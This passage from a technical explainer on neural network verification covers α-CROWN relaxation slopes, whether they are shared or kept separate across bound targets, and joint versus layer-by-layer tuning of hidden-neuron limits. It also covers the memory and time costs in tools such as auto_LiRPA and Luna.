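Here Aⱼ⁽ᵗ⁾ is the coefficient of target t on ReLU j, and x*ₜ is the worst input for that target. Plain gradient ascent on the sum takes the same steps as nine separate runs, and one differentiation gives all the derivatives. The steps also match if the optimizer rescales each slope's step by that slope's own past derivatives. They no longer match if the optimizer rescales the whole gradient by its norm, because a large derivative for one target then shortens the steps for all the others.

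A program could maximize the lowest of the nine bounds instead of their sum, since the proof depends on that one. Each step would then update only the slopes of the target with the lowest bound. Maximizing the sum also updates the slopes of targets that are already proved, but this doesn't worsen the other targets' bounds because each target has its own slopes.

The lowest bound can still determine when the optimization stops. auto_LiRPA's *Bound Options* documentation describes a rule that ends the search when the minimum bound over all the properties of a problem passes a threshold. By default, the library also keeps the slopes and bounds from the best iteration. Because each bound is valid on its own, a program can combine the best bound on one target from iteration 4 with the best bound on another from iteration 11.

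Keeping the best bound for each target can recover part of the tightness lost by sharing slopes. If a shared slope in the example passed through 0.5 and later reached 0, the program would keep −0.5 for d and 0 for r. But the search on the sum stopped at 0.4, so it did not reach the best value for r.

### Lower and upper bounds on the same target

The upper bound on a target is minus the lower bound on its negative, so it too is a separate target. In a network with one hidden layer, the two bounds never use the same slope, because a ReLU that is replaced by its lower line in one bound is replaced by its chord in the other. For d, the lower bound uses the first neuron's slope and the upper bound uses the second neuron's slope α₂, giving d ≤ 0.5 + |α₂ − 0.5|.

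With more layers, the same ReLU can have a positive coefficient in the lower-bound pass and a negative one in the upper-bound pass, because the two passes use different lines for the later ReLUs. Here is a small case, with x again between −1 and 1:

f(x) = 1.5·ReLU(x) − ReLU(z) + x, where z = 2·ReLU(x) − 1.

The terms 1.5·ReLU(x) and x reach the output through skip connections, which bypass the second hidden layer. Interval arithmetic bounds z between −1 and 1, so this neuron is unstable and its chord is z/2 + 1/2, which equals ReLU(x).

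- **Lower bound.** The coefficient on ReLU(z) is −1, so the pass uses the chord, and −ReLU(z) becomes −ReLU(x). This leaves 0.5·ReLU(x) + x. The coefficient on ReLU(x) is +0.5, and its lower line gives (1 + 0.5α)x, whose minimum is −1 − 0.5α. The best slope is 0, with a bound of −1.
- **Upper bound.** The pass now uses the lower line for ReLU(z). With slope 1 on that line, −ReLU(z) becomes −2·ReLU(x) + 1, which leaves −0.5·ReLU(x) + x + 1. The coefficient on ReLU(x) is −0.5, and its lower line gives (1 − 0.5α)x + 1, whose maximum is 2 − 0.5α. The best slope is 1, with a bound of 1.5.

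Both bounds are exact, since f(−1) = −1 and f(1) = 1.5, so the interval is 2.5 wide. If the two passes have to share α, the interval is 3 wide at every α. Retuning the slope on ReLU(z) as well reduces the width to 2.75 at best, with α = 0 and a slope of 0.75 on ReLU(z).

Luna optimizes the lower and upper output bounds in two separate runs, each with its own slopes. LeCates and Wu accept the extra computation because, they write, a single shared slope often gives less precise bounds.

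### Hidden neurons as targets

The limits l and u of a hidden neuron are bounds like any other, so each is a target with its own slopes. Chiu and colleagues express this compactly. They write α-CROWN as a function φ that takes a row of coefficients on a layer's outputs and returns a lower bound on the weighted sum, already maximized over the slopes. For a neuron in the next layer with incoming weights w and bias b,

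l = φ(w) + b and u = −φ(−w) + b.

The limits come from two calls with two different rows, and each call has its own maximization over slopes.

Wang and colleagues call the slopes in these calculations α′ and stress that they are independent of the slopes for the final output. A target in the third hidden layer has its own slope for every unstable ReLU in the first two layers, and the output has one for every unstable ReLU in the network. Targets in the first hidden layer have none. The final pass uses only the bounds l and u, which are valid whichever allowed slopes produced them, so the earlier passes can use different slopes for the same ReLUs.

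Suppose that d and r are the pre-activations of two neurons in a second hidden layer, so that more of the network follows. They now give four targets:

| Target | Slope for neuron 1 | Slope for neuron 2 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| lower limit of d | 0.5 | not used | l = −0.5 |
| upper limit of d | not used | 0.5 | u = 0.5 |
| lower limit of r | 0 | not used | l = 0 |
| upper limit of r | not used | not used | u = 1 |

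With its own slope of 0, r has a lower bound of l = 0, so its ReLU is stable and needs no relaxation in later passes. If r shared the slope 0.5 with d, its lower bound would be l = −0.5 and its ReLU would be unstable.

All nine output bounds use the same hidden-neuron bounds l and u. If the optimizer also adjusts the slopes used to compute l and u, each of those slopes receives gradient contributions from all nine output bounds, so optimizing the sum of the output bounds no longer splits into nine independent problems.

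### How the software keeps the slopes apart

Luna stores its slopes in a two-level map. One index is the layer that contains the ReLU, and the other, which LeCates and Wu call the start key, is where the backward pass began. In a network with three hidden layers, first-layer ReLUs can have up to three entries, for the passes from the second layer, the third layer and the output. Second-layer ReLUs can have up to two, and third-layer ReLUs only one. Luna then flattens all the entries into one list so that a single optimizer step updates every slope.

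The start key names a whole layer, so the stored array needs another dimension to separate the neurons within that layer. In auto_LiRPA, each hidden neuron has its own set of slopes by default. The use_shared_alpha option saves memory by using one set for all the neurons in a layer when computing those neurons' bounds. MathWorks lists sharing among the settings that the developers of α,β-CROWN provide for ACAS Xu, a family of small networks for aircraft collision avoidance. By default, auto_LiRPA optimizes only the last layer's bounds, and it optimizes the hidden neurons' bounds only if the user changes that setting.

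There are few measurements of how much sharing slopes loosens the bounds. According to the auto_LiRPA documentation, sharing slopes among the neurons of a layer gives a "slightly looser bound", but the documentation gives no figure. LeCates and Wu's remark concerns a different kind of sharing, between lower and upper bounds, and their experiments do not measure its effect. In the small networks above, sharing makes a proof fail that would otherwise succeed, but we chose those networks to make the conflict visible, so they provide little evidence of how often this happens in trained networks.

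## How does tuning the hidden-layer bounds improve the result?

The bounds l and u of a hidden neuron depend on relaxation slopes, just as the final bound does, so a verifier can tighten them by tuning those slopes. Once the slopes of the final pass are optimal, α-CROWN can raise the certified lower bound only by tightening l and u.

### What l and u change

When the program tunes the slopes, l and u affect the final bound only through the chord, the upper line u/(u−l) · (z−l), because the lower line αz contains neither limit. If a neuron's coefficient is positive, learning that the neuron is always on does not help, because its exact replacement z is the lower line with α = 1, which the search could already choose. The same is true of a neuron that is always off, whose exact replacement 0 is the lower line with α = 0.

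The chord lies furthest above the ReLU at z = 0, where the gap is −ul/(u−l). For l = −0.5 and u = 1.5, the gap is 0.375. Halving both l and u halves the gap, and when l rises to 0 the gap disappears because the chord becomes the line z. An unstable neuron with a negative coefficient A lowers the constant in the bound by |A| times this gap.

Looseness also accumulates from layer to layer. The bounds in the third hidden layer come from backward passes that use the chords of the second, so loose bounds in the second layer loosen those in the third, which in turn loosen those in the fourth. The bounds in the first hidden layer are already exact, so tuning can help only in networks with at least two hidden layers.

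### An example with two hidden layers

The two identical neurons need only one more ReLU to show the effect. Let x lie between −1 and 1, and let

h = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + 0.5 and f = −ReLU(h).

Since h is 0.5 for every x, the true minimum of f is −0.5.

With CROWN's slopes of 1, the backward passes for h give l = −0.5 and u = 1.5. The neuron h therefore counts as unstable. Its coefficient in f is −1, so the final pass replaces ReLU(h) with the chord 0.75h + 0.375:

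f ≥ −0.75h − 0.375.

Substituting the definition of h puts a coefficient of −0.75 on the first ReLU(x) and 0.75 on the second. The first gets its chord x/2 + 1/2, and the second gets its lower line cx, where c is the slope to tune. The result is

f ≥ 0.75(c − 0.5)x − 1.125,

whose minimum over x is −1.125 − 0.75|c − 0.5|. CROWN's c = 1 gives −1.5, and the best choice, c = 0.5, gives −1.125. No other value of c does better while l and u stay where they are.

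Tuning the slopes in the passes for h tightens its bounds. With slopes of 0.5, the difference of the two ReLUs lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so h lies between 0 and 1. The neuron is now stable, f equals −h on the whole box, and the final pass gives a lower bound of −1 − |c − 0.5|.

| Limits on h | Final slope c | Certified lower bound on f |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 and 1.5 | 1 | −1.5 |
| −0.5 and 1.5 | 0.5 | −1.125 |
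| 0 and 1 | 1 | −1.5 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.5 | −1 |

Tighter limits on h don't improve the bound here if c stays at 1, and they can even make it worse. Suppose c is 1 and u has fallen to 1 while l is still −0.5. The chord is then 2h/3 + 1/3 and the bound is −1.333. Raising l to 0 replaces the chord with h itself, and the bound drops to −1.5. This happens because h can reach 1.5 in the relaxed network when c = 1. That is above its upper limit of 1, where the old chord lies below the line h. Tuning c removes the problem.

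### Three ways to compute the limits

Verifiers differ in how much of this tuning they do.

1. *Frozen limits.* The program computes every l and u once, with slopes from a fixed rule, and then tunes only the slopes of the final pass. In the example it stops at −1.125.
2. *Layer-by-layer tuning.* The program works forward from the input and tunes the slopes behind each hidden limit to make that limit as tight as possible. It then tunes the final pass. In the example it reaches −1.
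3. *Joint tuning.* The program treats the final bound as a function of all the slopes, including the ones behind l and u. At every step it recomputes the hidden limits, computes the final bound from them, and differentiates through both. This also reaches −1 in the example.

Chiu and colleagues, whose function φ is already maximized over the slopes at each layer, describe α-CROWN as layer-by-layer tuning.

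Xu and colleagues tune the slopes for the hidden-layer bounds and the final bound jointly. Tuning the slopes tightens the hidden-layer bounds, which gives tighter ReLU relaxations for the next step. Wang and colleagues also tune jointly in the β-CROWN paper, but they call the earlier version "a weaker form of joint optimization". They say it uses a single slope per ReLU for all the hidden-layer bounds and the final bound. Their own method uses separate slopes for the final bound, but neurons in the same hidden layer share a set because a full set for every neuron would be too many slopes to optimize.

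Using a single slope per ReLU does not loosen either bound in the example, because the upper limit on h and the lower bound on f both use the lower line of the second neuron, and both are best at slope 0.5. If the best slopes differed, as they do for d and r in the previous section, a single slope could not be best for both targets.

For some very small networks (fully connected digit classifiers with at most eight layers of 200 neurons), Wang and colleagues, besides optimizing slopes, computed some of the hidden-layer bounds by mixed-integer programming, an exact but slow search. They gave this search 80% of the time budget. They found the tighter bounds helpful but write that the approach does not scale much further.

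By default, auto_LiRPA in effect freezes the hidden limits, but a program that calls the library can override this, so the default alone does not show how α,β-CROWN treats them in a given run. The algorithm in the β-CROWN paper tunes jointly once, before branch and bound starts, and then keeps the hidden limits except those of the neurons it splits. Wang and colleagues found that recomputing all the limits for every case took too much computation. The older limits are looser, but the program gets through many more cases, which they judged the better trade for most of their networks.

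### Differentiating through the limits

Joint tuning needs the derivative of the final bound g with respect to l and u. Take a hidden neuron whose coefficient A in the final pass is negative, and let z̃ be the neuron's value when the worst input runs through the relaxed network. The chord contributes A · u(z̃ − l)/(u − l) to the bound. Differentiating this gives

∂g/∂l = |A| · u(u − z̃)/(u − l)²

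∂g/∂u = −|A| · |l|(z̃ − l)/(u − l)².

As long as z̃ lies between l and u, raising l or lowering u never lowers the final bound. The size of the gain depends on z̃ because the chord touches the ReLU at both ends of the interval, so l has no effect when z̃ equals u, and u has no effect when z̃ equals l. Since l and u are themselves certified bounds, their derivatives with respect to their own slopes have the same form as the final bound's, a coefficient times a relaxed value. Automatic differentiation multiplies these derivatives by the final bound's derivatives with respect to l and u.

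In the example, let a be the slope used to compute l, b the slope used to compute u, and c, as before, the slope in the final pass. All three start at 1. The worst input is x = −1, where the relaxed value of h is 1.5, which equals u. The bound's derivatives are therefore 0 for a, −0.25 for b and −0.75 for c. A step of size 0.2 leaves a at 1, lowers b to 0.95 and c to 0.85, and raises the bound from −1.5 to −1.376. The relaxed value of h is now 1.35, below the new u of 1.45, so a has a small nonzero derivative and the next step changes it too.

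Plain gradient ascent moves b three times more slowly than c here. Wang and colleagues use Adam, an optimizer that largely evens out such differences, for 20 steps with a learning rate that starts at 0.1 and shrinks by 2% each step. A slope whose derivative stays steady can then move by about 1.66 in total, enough to cross the whole interval from 0 to 1.

Once c reaches 0.5, the bound in the example simplifies to

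−1 − pq/(1 + p + q), where p = |a − 0.5| and q = |b − 0.5|.

The bound is −1 if either p or q is zero, so one tight limit on h is enough. If l is 0, the neuron is stable and u no longer matters. If u is 1, the chord is exact at h = 1, the largest value the relaxed network now allows. Joint tuning may therefore finish with one limit still loose, whereas layer-by-layer tuning would have used steps to tighten both.

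The formula also shows that the joint problem is not concave. The slopes a = 0.5, b = 1 and a = 1, b = 0.5 both give a bound of −1, but their midpoint, a = b = 0.75, gives about −1.042. A concave function can't be lower at a midpoint than at both ends. In a larger network, gradient ascent may stop at slopes that aren't the best, though the bound is still sound.

If every hidden-layer bound has its own slopes, joint tuning and layer-by-layer tuning have the same best possible result. Tightening a hidden-layer bound that comes from these relaxations shrinks the triangle around the ReLU, so it never lowers the best final bound that the final slopes can reach. It also doesn't worsen other bounds in the same layer. The best joint solution can therefore have every hidden-layer bound at its own best value, which is also what layer-by-layer tuning aims for. In practice, neurons share slopes and the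 optimizer takes only a few dozen steps, so improving one bound can come at the expense of others in the same layer. Joint tuning then has an advantage because its gradients weight each hidden-layer bound by its effect on the final bound.

### Combining limits from different steps

Joint tuning can loosen a hidden limit from one step to the next. This happens when the limit shares a slope with others that gain more from the change, or when a step overshoots. The program does not have to accept the looser value. Let l⁽ᵗ⁾ and u⁽ᵗ⁾ be the limits it found for a hidden neuron at step t. Each pair is sound, so for every x in the box

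l⁽¹⁾ ≤ z(x) ≤ u⁽¹⁾, l⁽²⁾ ≤ z(x) ≤ u⁽²⁾, and so on.

All of these inequalities hold for the same x, so z(x) lies between the largest lower limit and the smallest upper limit. The program can use this narrower interval, much as it can keep the best bound on each output.

The same argument applies to later layers. The combined bounds in the second hidden layer are valid, so the chords built on them are valid, and so are the third-layer bounds that follow from those chords. Luna's rule against loosening hidden-layer bounds relies on the same fact.

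A program that reports a final bound therefore has to store the limits it used along with the slopes, because the last slopes alone may not reproduce them. When an old limit is tighter than the new one, the new one does not affect the result. If the program differentiates through the comparison, the new limit contributes nothing to the derivatives with respect to the current slopes until it becomes tighter than the old one.

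With exact arithmetic, the combined interval always contains the neuron's value at x₀, so it can't be empty. An empty interval at this stage would indicate a rounding problem or a bug. In branch and bound, an interval can also be empty because the case contains no inputs.

### Why joint tuning can beat a linear program

With l and u fixed, the best final slopes can only match the LP bound. In the example, the linear program with l = −0.5 and u = 1.5 also gives −1.125. Its solution has x = 0, h = 1 and a value of 1.125 for ReLU(h), although ReLU(1) is 1. The first-layer constraints already keep h at or below 1, but the chord still runs to u = 1.5, which allows the extra 0.125. Tuning the hidden-layer bounds together with the final slopes moves the chord and raises the bound to −1.

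A linear program can't make the same correction by treating l and u as variables. The chord constraint, multiplied out, reads

(u − l) · ReLU(h) ≤ uh − ul,

and it would then contain products of variables, which a linear program doesn't allow. The roles conflict as well. The program minimizes over the values in the network, while the verifier needs the limits that make this minimum as high as possible.

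Xu and colleagues illustrate the effect with a plot of a lower bound over 200 gradient steps. A linear program built on hidden-layer bounds from fixed-rule slopes gives a much tighter bound than the untuned backward pass. Tuning then raises the α-CROWN bound, which quickly passes the linear program's. When they rebuild the linear program with the tuned hidden-layer bounds, its optimum is slightly tighter than α-CROWN's. A small gap is expected because gradient ascent only approaches the best final slopes, and their version also has to use the same slopes to compute the hidden-layer bounds. Their verifier falls back on the rebuilt linear program when the number of unsettled cases in branch and bound reaches 12,000.

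Wang and colleagues compared the methods more broadly, using 200 test images for each of seven image classifiers and counting the images for which each method proved that no small change alters the label. The table shows three of the networks, one for handwritten digits and two for CIFAR-10 photographs. Wong and Kolter's method is an earlier form of bound propagation.

| Final bound | Hidden limits from | Digits, CNN-A-Adv | Photographs, CNN-B-Adv | Photographs, CNN-A-Mix |
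|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN | CROWN | 1.0% | 21.5% | 23.5% |
| α-CROWN | joint tuning | 14.0% | 21.5% | 25.0% |
| Linear program | Wong and Kolter | 0.5% | 14.5% | 19.0% |
| Linear program | CROWN | 3.5% | 21.5% | 24.0% |
| Linear program | joint tuning | 14.0% | 21.5% | 25.0% |

α-CROWN had a large advantage only on the digit network, where it verified 28 images (14%) and the linear program with CROWN's bounds verified 7. It verified two more images than the linear program on CNN-A-Mix and one more on another network, and the two tied on the remaining four. Even on the digit network, the 14% it verified is far below the 76.5% of images that withstood an attack.

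The linear program's results also depended on the hidden-layer bounds it was given. With Wong and Kolter's bounds, it verified fewer images than plain CROWN on six of the seven networks and the same number on the seventh, even though CROWN tunes nothing. With the jointly tuned bounds, it verified the same number of images as α-CROWN on all seven.

α-CROWN can beat linear programming only when the linear program uses fixed hidden-layer limits from a weaker method. Xu and colleagues' poster on the paper compares their bounds with "regular LP verifiers", which fits that reading. One could instead solve two linear programs for every hidden neuron, layer by layer, and use the results as limits in the final program. In the example, this gives limits of 0 and 1 for h and a final bound of −1. Tuned slopes can't beat this procedure, because at each layer they can at best equal the linear program.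 The obstacle is the number of programs. The smallest network in Xu and colleagues' experiments has 3,172 ReLUs, so it could need up to 6,344 linear programs before the final one.

Tighter bounds do not always make a complete verifier faster. Wang and colleagues ran β-CROWN with and without joint tuning on three CIFAR-10 networks, with 100 properties each. Joint tuning cut the average time from 140 to 118 seconds on the Base network and from 91 to 78 seconds on Wide. On Deep, whose properties take only a few seconds to settle, it raised the time from 5.2 to 5.7 seconds. The share of properties that timed out did not change on any of the three networks.

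## How much memory and time do the slopes need?

Joint tuning needs slopes for the bounds on every hidden neuron as well as for the output, and a hidden layer has far more neurons than a classifier has classes. In a wide network, these slopes can take more memory than the network itself. Programs therefore omit some slopes or share them among several bounds, and some of these changes loosen the output bound.

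### Counting the slopes

Take a fully connected network with K hidden layers of d neurons, and suppose as the worst case that every ReLU is unstable. A neuron in hidden layer i has two limits, l and u, and each comes from its own backward pass. The pass crosses the i − 1 earlier ReLU layers and needs a slope for each of their (i − 1)d ReLUs. The neuron therefore needs 2(i − 1)d slopes, and the d neurons of its layer need 2(i − 1)d² together. Adding up the layers gives

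2d² · (0 + 1 + … + (K − 1)) = K(K − 1)d².

In the β-CROWN paper, Wang and colleagues put this count on the order of L²d² for L layers. Their method shares one set of slopes among the neurons of a layer, so target layer i needs only 2(i − 1)d slopes and the total falls to K(K − 1)d, on the order of L²d.

With five hidden layers, K(K − 1) is 20. A 32-bit number takes 4 bytes, so the slopes need:

| Slopes for | 1,000 neurons per layer | 10,000 neurons per layer |
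|---|---|---|
| hidden limits, a separate set for each | 20 million (80 MB) | 2 billion (8 GB) |
| hidden limits, shared within each layer | 20,000 (80 KB) | 200,000 (800 KB) |
| one output target | 5,000 (20 KB) | 50,000 (200 KB) |

Gradient ascent increases the memory needed because it computes a derivative for every slope. Adam, the optimizer Wang and colleagues use, also keeps two running averages per slope, and auto_LiRPA by default saves the slopes from the best step. Including the slope itself, that makes five numbers per slope, so separate slopes take up to 400 MB in the narrower network and 40 GB in the wider one.

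A fifth of these slopes, 4 million of 20 million, are never used. In the ReLU layer directly before a target, the coefficients are the target's incoming weights, and they change sign between the pass for l and the pass for u. Each ReLU there has a positive coefficient in at most one of the two passes, so at least one of its two slopes is unused.

The network has (K − 1)d² weights between its hidden layers, and K times as many slopes. The ratio is usually much higher in convolutional networks, because a convolution applies the same few weights at every position of an image, while every position has its own ReLU. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, estimate that one classifier of small photographs has about 95 MB of weights and more than 4 GB of slopes.

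### What else fills the memory

A backward pass carries a matrix of coefficients with one row per target and one column per neuron of the layer it has reached. When the targets are a whole hidden layer and both layers have d neurons, the matrix has d² entries for each of the two limits, which is 400 MB per limit at 10,000 neurons. Plain CROWN can discard each matrix once it has computed the next, so it stores only a few at a time.

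Tuning removes that freedom because the derivative for a slope is its ReLU's coefficient times the neuron's relaxed value. The program therefore has to keep the coefficients at every ReLU until it has differentiated the bound. There are as many coefficients as separate slopes, one for each combination of ReLU, target and limit. Joint tuning therefore stores at least another K(K − 1)d² numbers, again 80 MB or 8 GB in the example.

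Sharing slopes does not remove these coefficients, because the neurons of a layer still have different weights. The drop from 8 GB to 800 KB in the table is only for the slopes, and a joint tuning step on the wider network still needs gigabytes. A program can recompute the coefficients during differentiation instead of storing them, but this takes extra time.

Branch and bound multiplies the memory by the number of subproblems in a batch. According to Li and colleagues, α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of subproblems at once on a graphics processor. Even with frozen hidden limits, each subproblem has its own Kd slopes for every output target. With one target, the batch's slopes outnumber a single full set of hidden-limit slopes once the batch exceeds (K − 1)d subproblems, which is 4,000 in the network with 1,000 neurons per layer.

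Which item is largest depends on what the program is doing:

| Task | Largest use of memory |
|---|---|
| Plain CROWN on a wide fully connected network | weights and coefficient matrices |
| Joint tuning, separate slopes | slopes with their optimizer state, and stored coefficients |
| Joint tuning, shared slopes | stored coefficients |
| Branch and bound, frozen hidden limits | everything the program keeps for each subproblem |

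Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured the last case on a digit classifier with 256 neurons per layer and about 1.5 MB of weights. Over ten rounds of branch and bound, memory peaked at 212 MB with batches of 512 subproblems and at 1,537 MB with batches of 4,096. A straight line through these two points gives a fixed memory use of about 22 MB plus 0.37 MB per subproblem.

They attribute almost all of this memory to the slopes, but they measured only total memory, not the slopes' share. The network has at most 1,536 ReLUs, so one slope per ReLU for a single target takes about 6 KB, a sixtieth of the 0.37 MB. Slopes for nine targets, with gradients, Adam's averages and a saved copy, would need about 0.28 MB. The stored coefficients and the limits l and u also grow with the batch. The test does show that the weights take up negligible memory here.

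### Ways to save memory, and their price

Several settings reduce memory use and time. In the table, names that begin with "General" or "Solver" come from the MathWorks documentation for a MATLAB interface to α,β-CROWN, and the others come from auto_LiRPA.

| Saving | Setting | Default | Effect on the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slopes only for unstable ReLUs | GeneralSparseAlpha | on | none |
| Backward passes only for hidden neurons that need them | GeneralSparseInterm | on | none |
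| Convolution coefficients stored as patches | GeneralConvMode | "patches" | none |
| One set of slopes per layer of targets | use_shared_alpha | off | can be looser |
| Frozen hidden limits | fix_intermediate_layer_bounds | on | can be looser |
| Smaller batches | SolverBatchSize | varies | none on each bound, but slower |

Only unstable ReLUs need slopes, because a stable ReLU has an exact replacement. If 100 of the 1,000 neurons in each layer are unstable, the number of slopes falls from 20 million to 2 million. The saving can be smaller in a batch, because a ReLU may be stable in one subproblem and unstable in another, and a rectangular array needs a column for every ReLU that is unstable in any subproblem.

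**Fewer hidden targets.** If interval arithmetic already shows that a neuron is stable, the program can skip the two backward passes for its limits. In the example, this cuts the number of slopes from 2 million to 200,000. It also removes 90% of the rows from the coefficient matrices, which sharing slopes cannot do. The shortcut is harmless because a stable neuron's exact replacement, z or 0, contains neither l nor u. LeCates and Wu instead justify it in Luna by arguing that the interval limits of a stable neuron are already as tight as CROWN's, which isn't true in general. For example, interval arithmetic may place a neuron between 1 and 9 where CROWN would find 3 and 7.

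Luna also uses the interval limits to decide which ReLUs get slopes. Since these limits are looser than CROWN's, Luna may create slopes for neurons that CROWN would prove stable. This wastes some memory but does not loosen the bound.

A neuron in a convolutional layer depends on only a small patch of the image, so most of its coefficients are zero. After two 3-by-3 convolutions, for example, a neuron sees a 5-by-5 patch. If the earlier layer has 64 channels of 32 by 32 positions, a full row of coefficients has 65,536 entries, but at most 1,600 can be nonzero. Storing only the patch gives the same bound. MathWorks describes this "patches" mode as efficient but warns that it may not support all architectures. The "matrix" mode is slower but supports more.

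Sharing slopes within a layer cannot improve the best achievable bound, because separate slopes could always take the same values. Alberti's *Merge branch 'feature/michele/abcrown-config' into 'master'* adds a configuration file for the ACAS Xu aircraft networks that turns sharing on, with the comment that it "produces slightly looser bounds". Neither the comment nor the auto_LiRPA documentation gives a figure.

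Sharing slopes can save memory even on the ACAS Xu networks, which have only six hidden layers of 50 neurons, because the subproblems are processed in large batches. If every subproblem is a smaller box of inputs with its own limits on the hidden neurons, separate slopes take 30 × 50² = 75,000 numbers per subproblem, or 300 KB. The settings that MathWorks reproduces for these networks use batches of 1,000, so separate slopes would take 300 MB, compared with 6 MB when shared, not counting gradients and optimizer state. However, the same settings use plain CROWN as the bounding method, so it is unclear whether the program tunes any slopes on these networks.

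The neurons in one channel of a convolutional layer apply the same weights at different places in the image, so a program can give each channel its own set of slopes as a compromise between separate slopes and full sharing. A layer of 64 channels with 16 by 16 positions then needs 64 sets, compared with 16,384 for separate slopes and one for full sharing. The best bound this scheme can reach lies between the bounds for the other two. Neurons in the same channel look at different parts of the image and have different worst inputs, so a slope that suits one may not suit another.

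Freezing the hidden limits removes all the hidden-limit slopes and the coefficients stored for their derivatives. It also gives up the gain from joint tuning, which in Wang and colleagues' comparison was large on the digit network and absent on one of the photograph networks. For properties that are easy to verify, looser bounds can be the better choice because they take less time to compute. The project page Beta-CROWN gives this explanation for the small slowdown from joint tuning on the Deep network.

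Halving the batch size nearly halves memory use in Vorobyov and Ilyushin's digit test, and every subproblem still gets the same bound. But the verifier needs more rounds to process the same subproblems, so it may run out of time before it settles the property.

### The time for one step

A backward pass with tuned slopes does the same arithmetic as a CROWN pass. Li and colleagues compare its running time to an ordinary gradient pass through the network. The time a tuning step takes therefore depends mainly on how many rows of coefficients the program propagates backward.

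With five hidden layers of 1,000 neurons again, and 1,000 inputs, moving one row back through one weight matrix takes a million multiplications. The final pass for one target crosses five matrices, so it takes 5 million. The hidden limits need 2,000 rows for each of layers 2 to 5, two per neuron. Layer 2's rows cross one matrix, and each later layer's rows cross one more, up to four for layer 5. That makes 20 billion multiplications, 4,000 times as many as the final pass. A plain CROWN run does both calculations once, so nearly all its arithmetic goes into the hidden limits.

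Differentiating roughly doubles the cost of a step, because each multiplication by a weight matrix needs another on the way back. This gives two very different prices for tuning:

- **Hidden limits recomputed at every step.** One step costs about as much as two CROWN runs, so 20 steps cost about 40 runs.
- **Hidden limits frozen.** Twenty steps on one target take about 200 million multiplications, or 1% of the initial CROWN run. With nine targets the share is 9%.

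These are counts of multiplications. The difference in running time is smaller on a graphics processor, which handles thousands of rows at once. Overhead also takes up much of the running time of small passes.

Le and colleagues estimate that T tuning steps require T full backward passes. Their pseudocode recomputes the bounds of every layer in each step, so it needs about as much computation as the first case, plus differentiation. Luna works the same way, but it skips the backward passes for the first hidden layer, where interval arithmetic is exact, and for any layer without unstable neurons. Because Luna optimizes lower and upper output bounds in separate runs, computing both takes about twice as much work as computing one.

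### What Luna's measurements show

LeCates and Wu also measured running time when they compared Luna with auto_LiRPA on 11 problem sets, with a limit of 300 seconds per problem. On 40 processor cores without a graphics processor, Luna returned bounds in time for 1,974 of 2,004 problems and auto_LiRPA for 1,887, whether or not the bounds proved the property. The table gives average times in seconds for four of the sets, counting only the problems that both tools finished.

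| Problem set | Luna, cores only | auto_LiRPA, cores only | Luna, with graphics processor | auto_LiRPA, with graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, 100 classes | 44.9 | 136.6 | 13.3 | 25.4 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 18.6 | 45.0 | 14.5 | 21.2 |
| Malware classification | 4.3 | 5.3 | 2.8 | 7.7 |
| Sentence classification | 0.5 | 5.1 | 2.3 | 8.4 |

Luna was faster on all 11 sets in both settings, but much of the difference has little to do with tuning slopes. On two tiny networks, where the analysis takes almost no time, Luna needed 0.53 seconds and auto_LiRPA about 4.8. LeCates and Wu attribute this 4.3-second gap to starting Python and its libraries. In the runs without a graphics processor, the difference was between 1 and 5.6 seconds on nine of the 11 sets, so start-up could explain most of it. On five of those nine, including the malware set, the difference was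 smaller than the start-up gap, so auto_LiRPA may have been faster once it was running. On the photograph and lattice sets, Luna was much faster even after accounting for start-up.

With a GPU, both tools finished every problem, and Luna was 5 to 12 seconds faster on every set. The sentence classifiers, which have about 4,000 parameters each, ran more slowly with the GPU than without it. A few seconds of start-up would matter little for a verifier that calls the bound propagator once per problem and then runs for minutes, but they make up most of the waiting time for a quick check on a small network.

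LeCates and Wu set the number of steps and the learning rate but left each tool's other settings at their defaults. If auto_LiRPA's defaults kept its hidden-layer bounds fixed, Luna did more computation per step, which could also explain some of its tighter bounds.

Luna's rule against loosening hidden limits needs only two stored numbers per neuron. When a stored limit is tighter than the new one, Luna uses the stored one but differentiates as if it had used the new one. The slopes behind a limit that has become loose still receive a derivative, so the search can tighten that limit again. This derivative of the bound is inexact, but that cannot make the bound unsound.

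LeCates and Wu measured time and bound width but did not measure memory. Luna tunes slopes only for ReLUs, and at the time of the paper it supported 11 of the 16 regular problem sets in the competition.

### Spreading the memory over several graphics processors

A program that runs out of memory on one graphics processor can split its large arrays across several, as developers of large language models do during training. Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two versions of this technique to auto_LiRPA and α,β-CROWN and tested them on two processors.

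In *tensor parallelism*, each processor holds part of the weights and part of the coefficient matrices and does its share of every multiplication. *Fully sharded data parallelism* splits only the stored weights. Each processor gathers a layer's complete weight matrix just before using it, does all the arithmetic itself, and then deletes the matrix. The table shows the peak memory in megabytes.

| Test | Method | One processor | Two processors, each |
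|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN, one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons | tensor parallelism | 26,826 | 13,513 |
| CROWN, 4 layers of 4,096 neurons | fully sharded | 3,800 | 2,527 |
| CROWN, 8 layers of 4,096 neurons | fully sharded | 16,726 | 10,232 |
| Branch and bound, digit classifier, batch of 4,096 | fully sharded | 1,537 | 1,541 |
| Branch and bound, medium photograph network, batch of 64 | fully sharded | 960 | 930 |
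| α-CROWN, large photograph network | fully sharded | 4,611 | 4,642 |

Tensor parallelism halves peak memory, but it loosens the bounds of deeper networks. Exact CROWN limits for neurons inside a split section would need communication between the processors at every step, so Vorobyov and Ilyushin use interval arithmetic there. With two layers of 256 neurons, the bounds differed from the single-processor ones by less than a millionth. With four layers the lower bound was too low by 5.6, and with six layers by 792. The bounds are still sound, but the six-layer one is too loose for most proofs.

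Full sharding gave bounds identical to the last bit in every comparison, since it changes only where the weights are stored. It also saved a third or more of the memory on wide networks, though the cause is less clear. In the test with 4 layers of 4,096 neurons, the weights need less than 300 MB, but the single processor held 2,272 MB before it computed any bounds. With sharding, each processor held 417 MB, a larger saving than splitting the arrays in two can explain. Vorobyov and Ilyushin suggest that auto_LiRPA allocates other buffers while it sets up the network and that their version avoids them. If so, a change to the single-processor program might save much of the same memory without a second processor.

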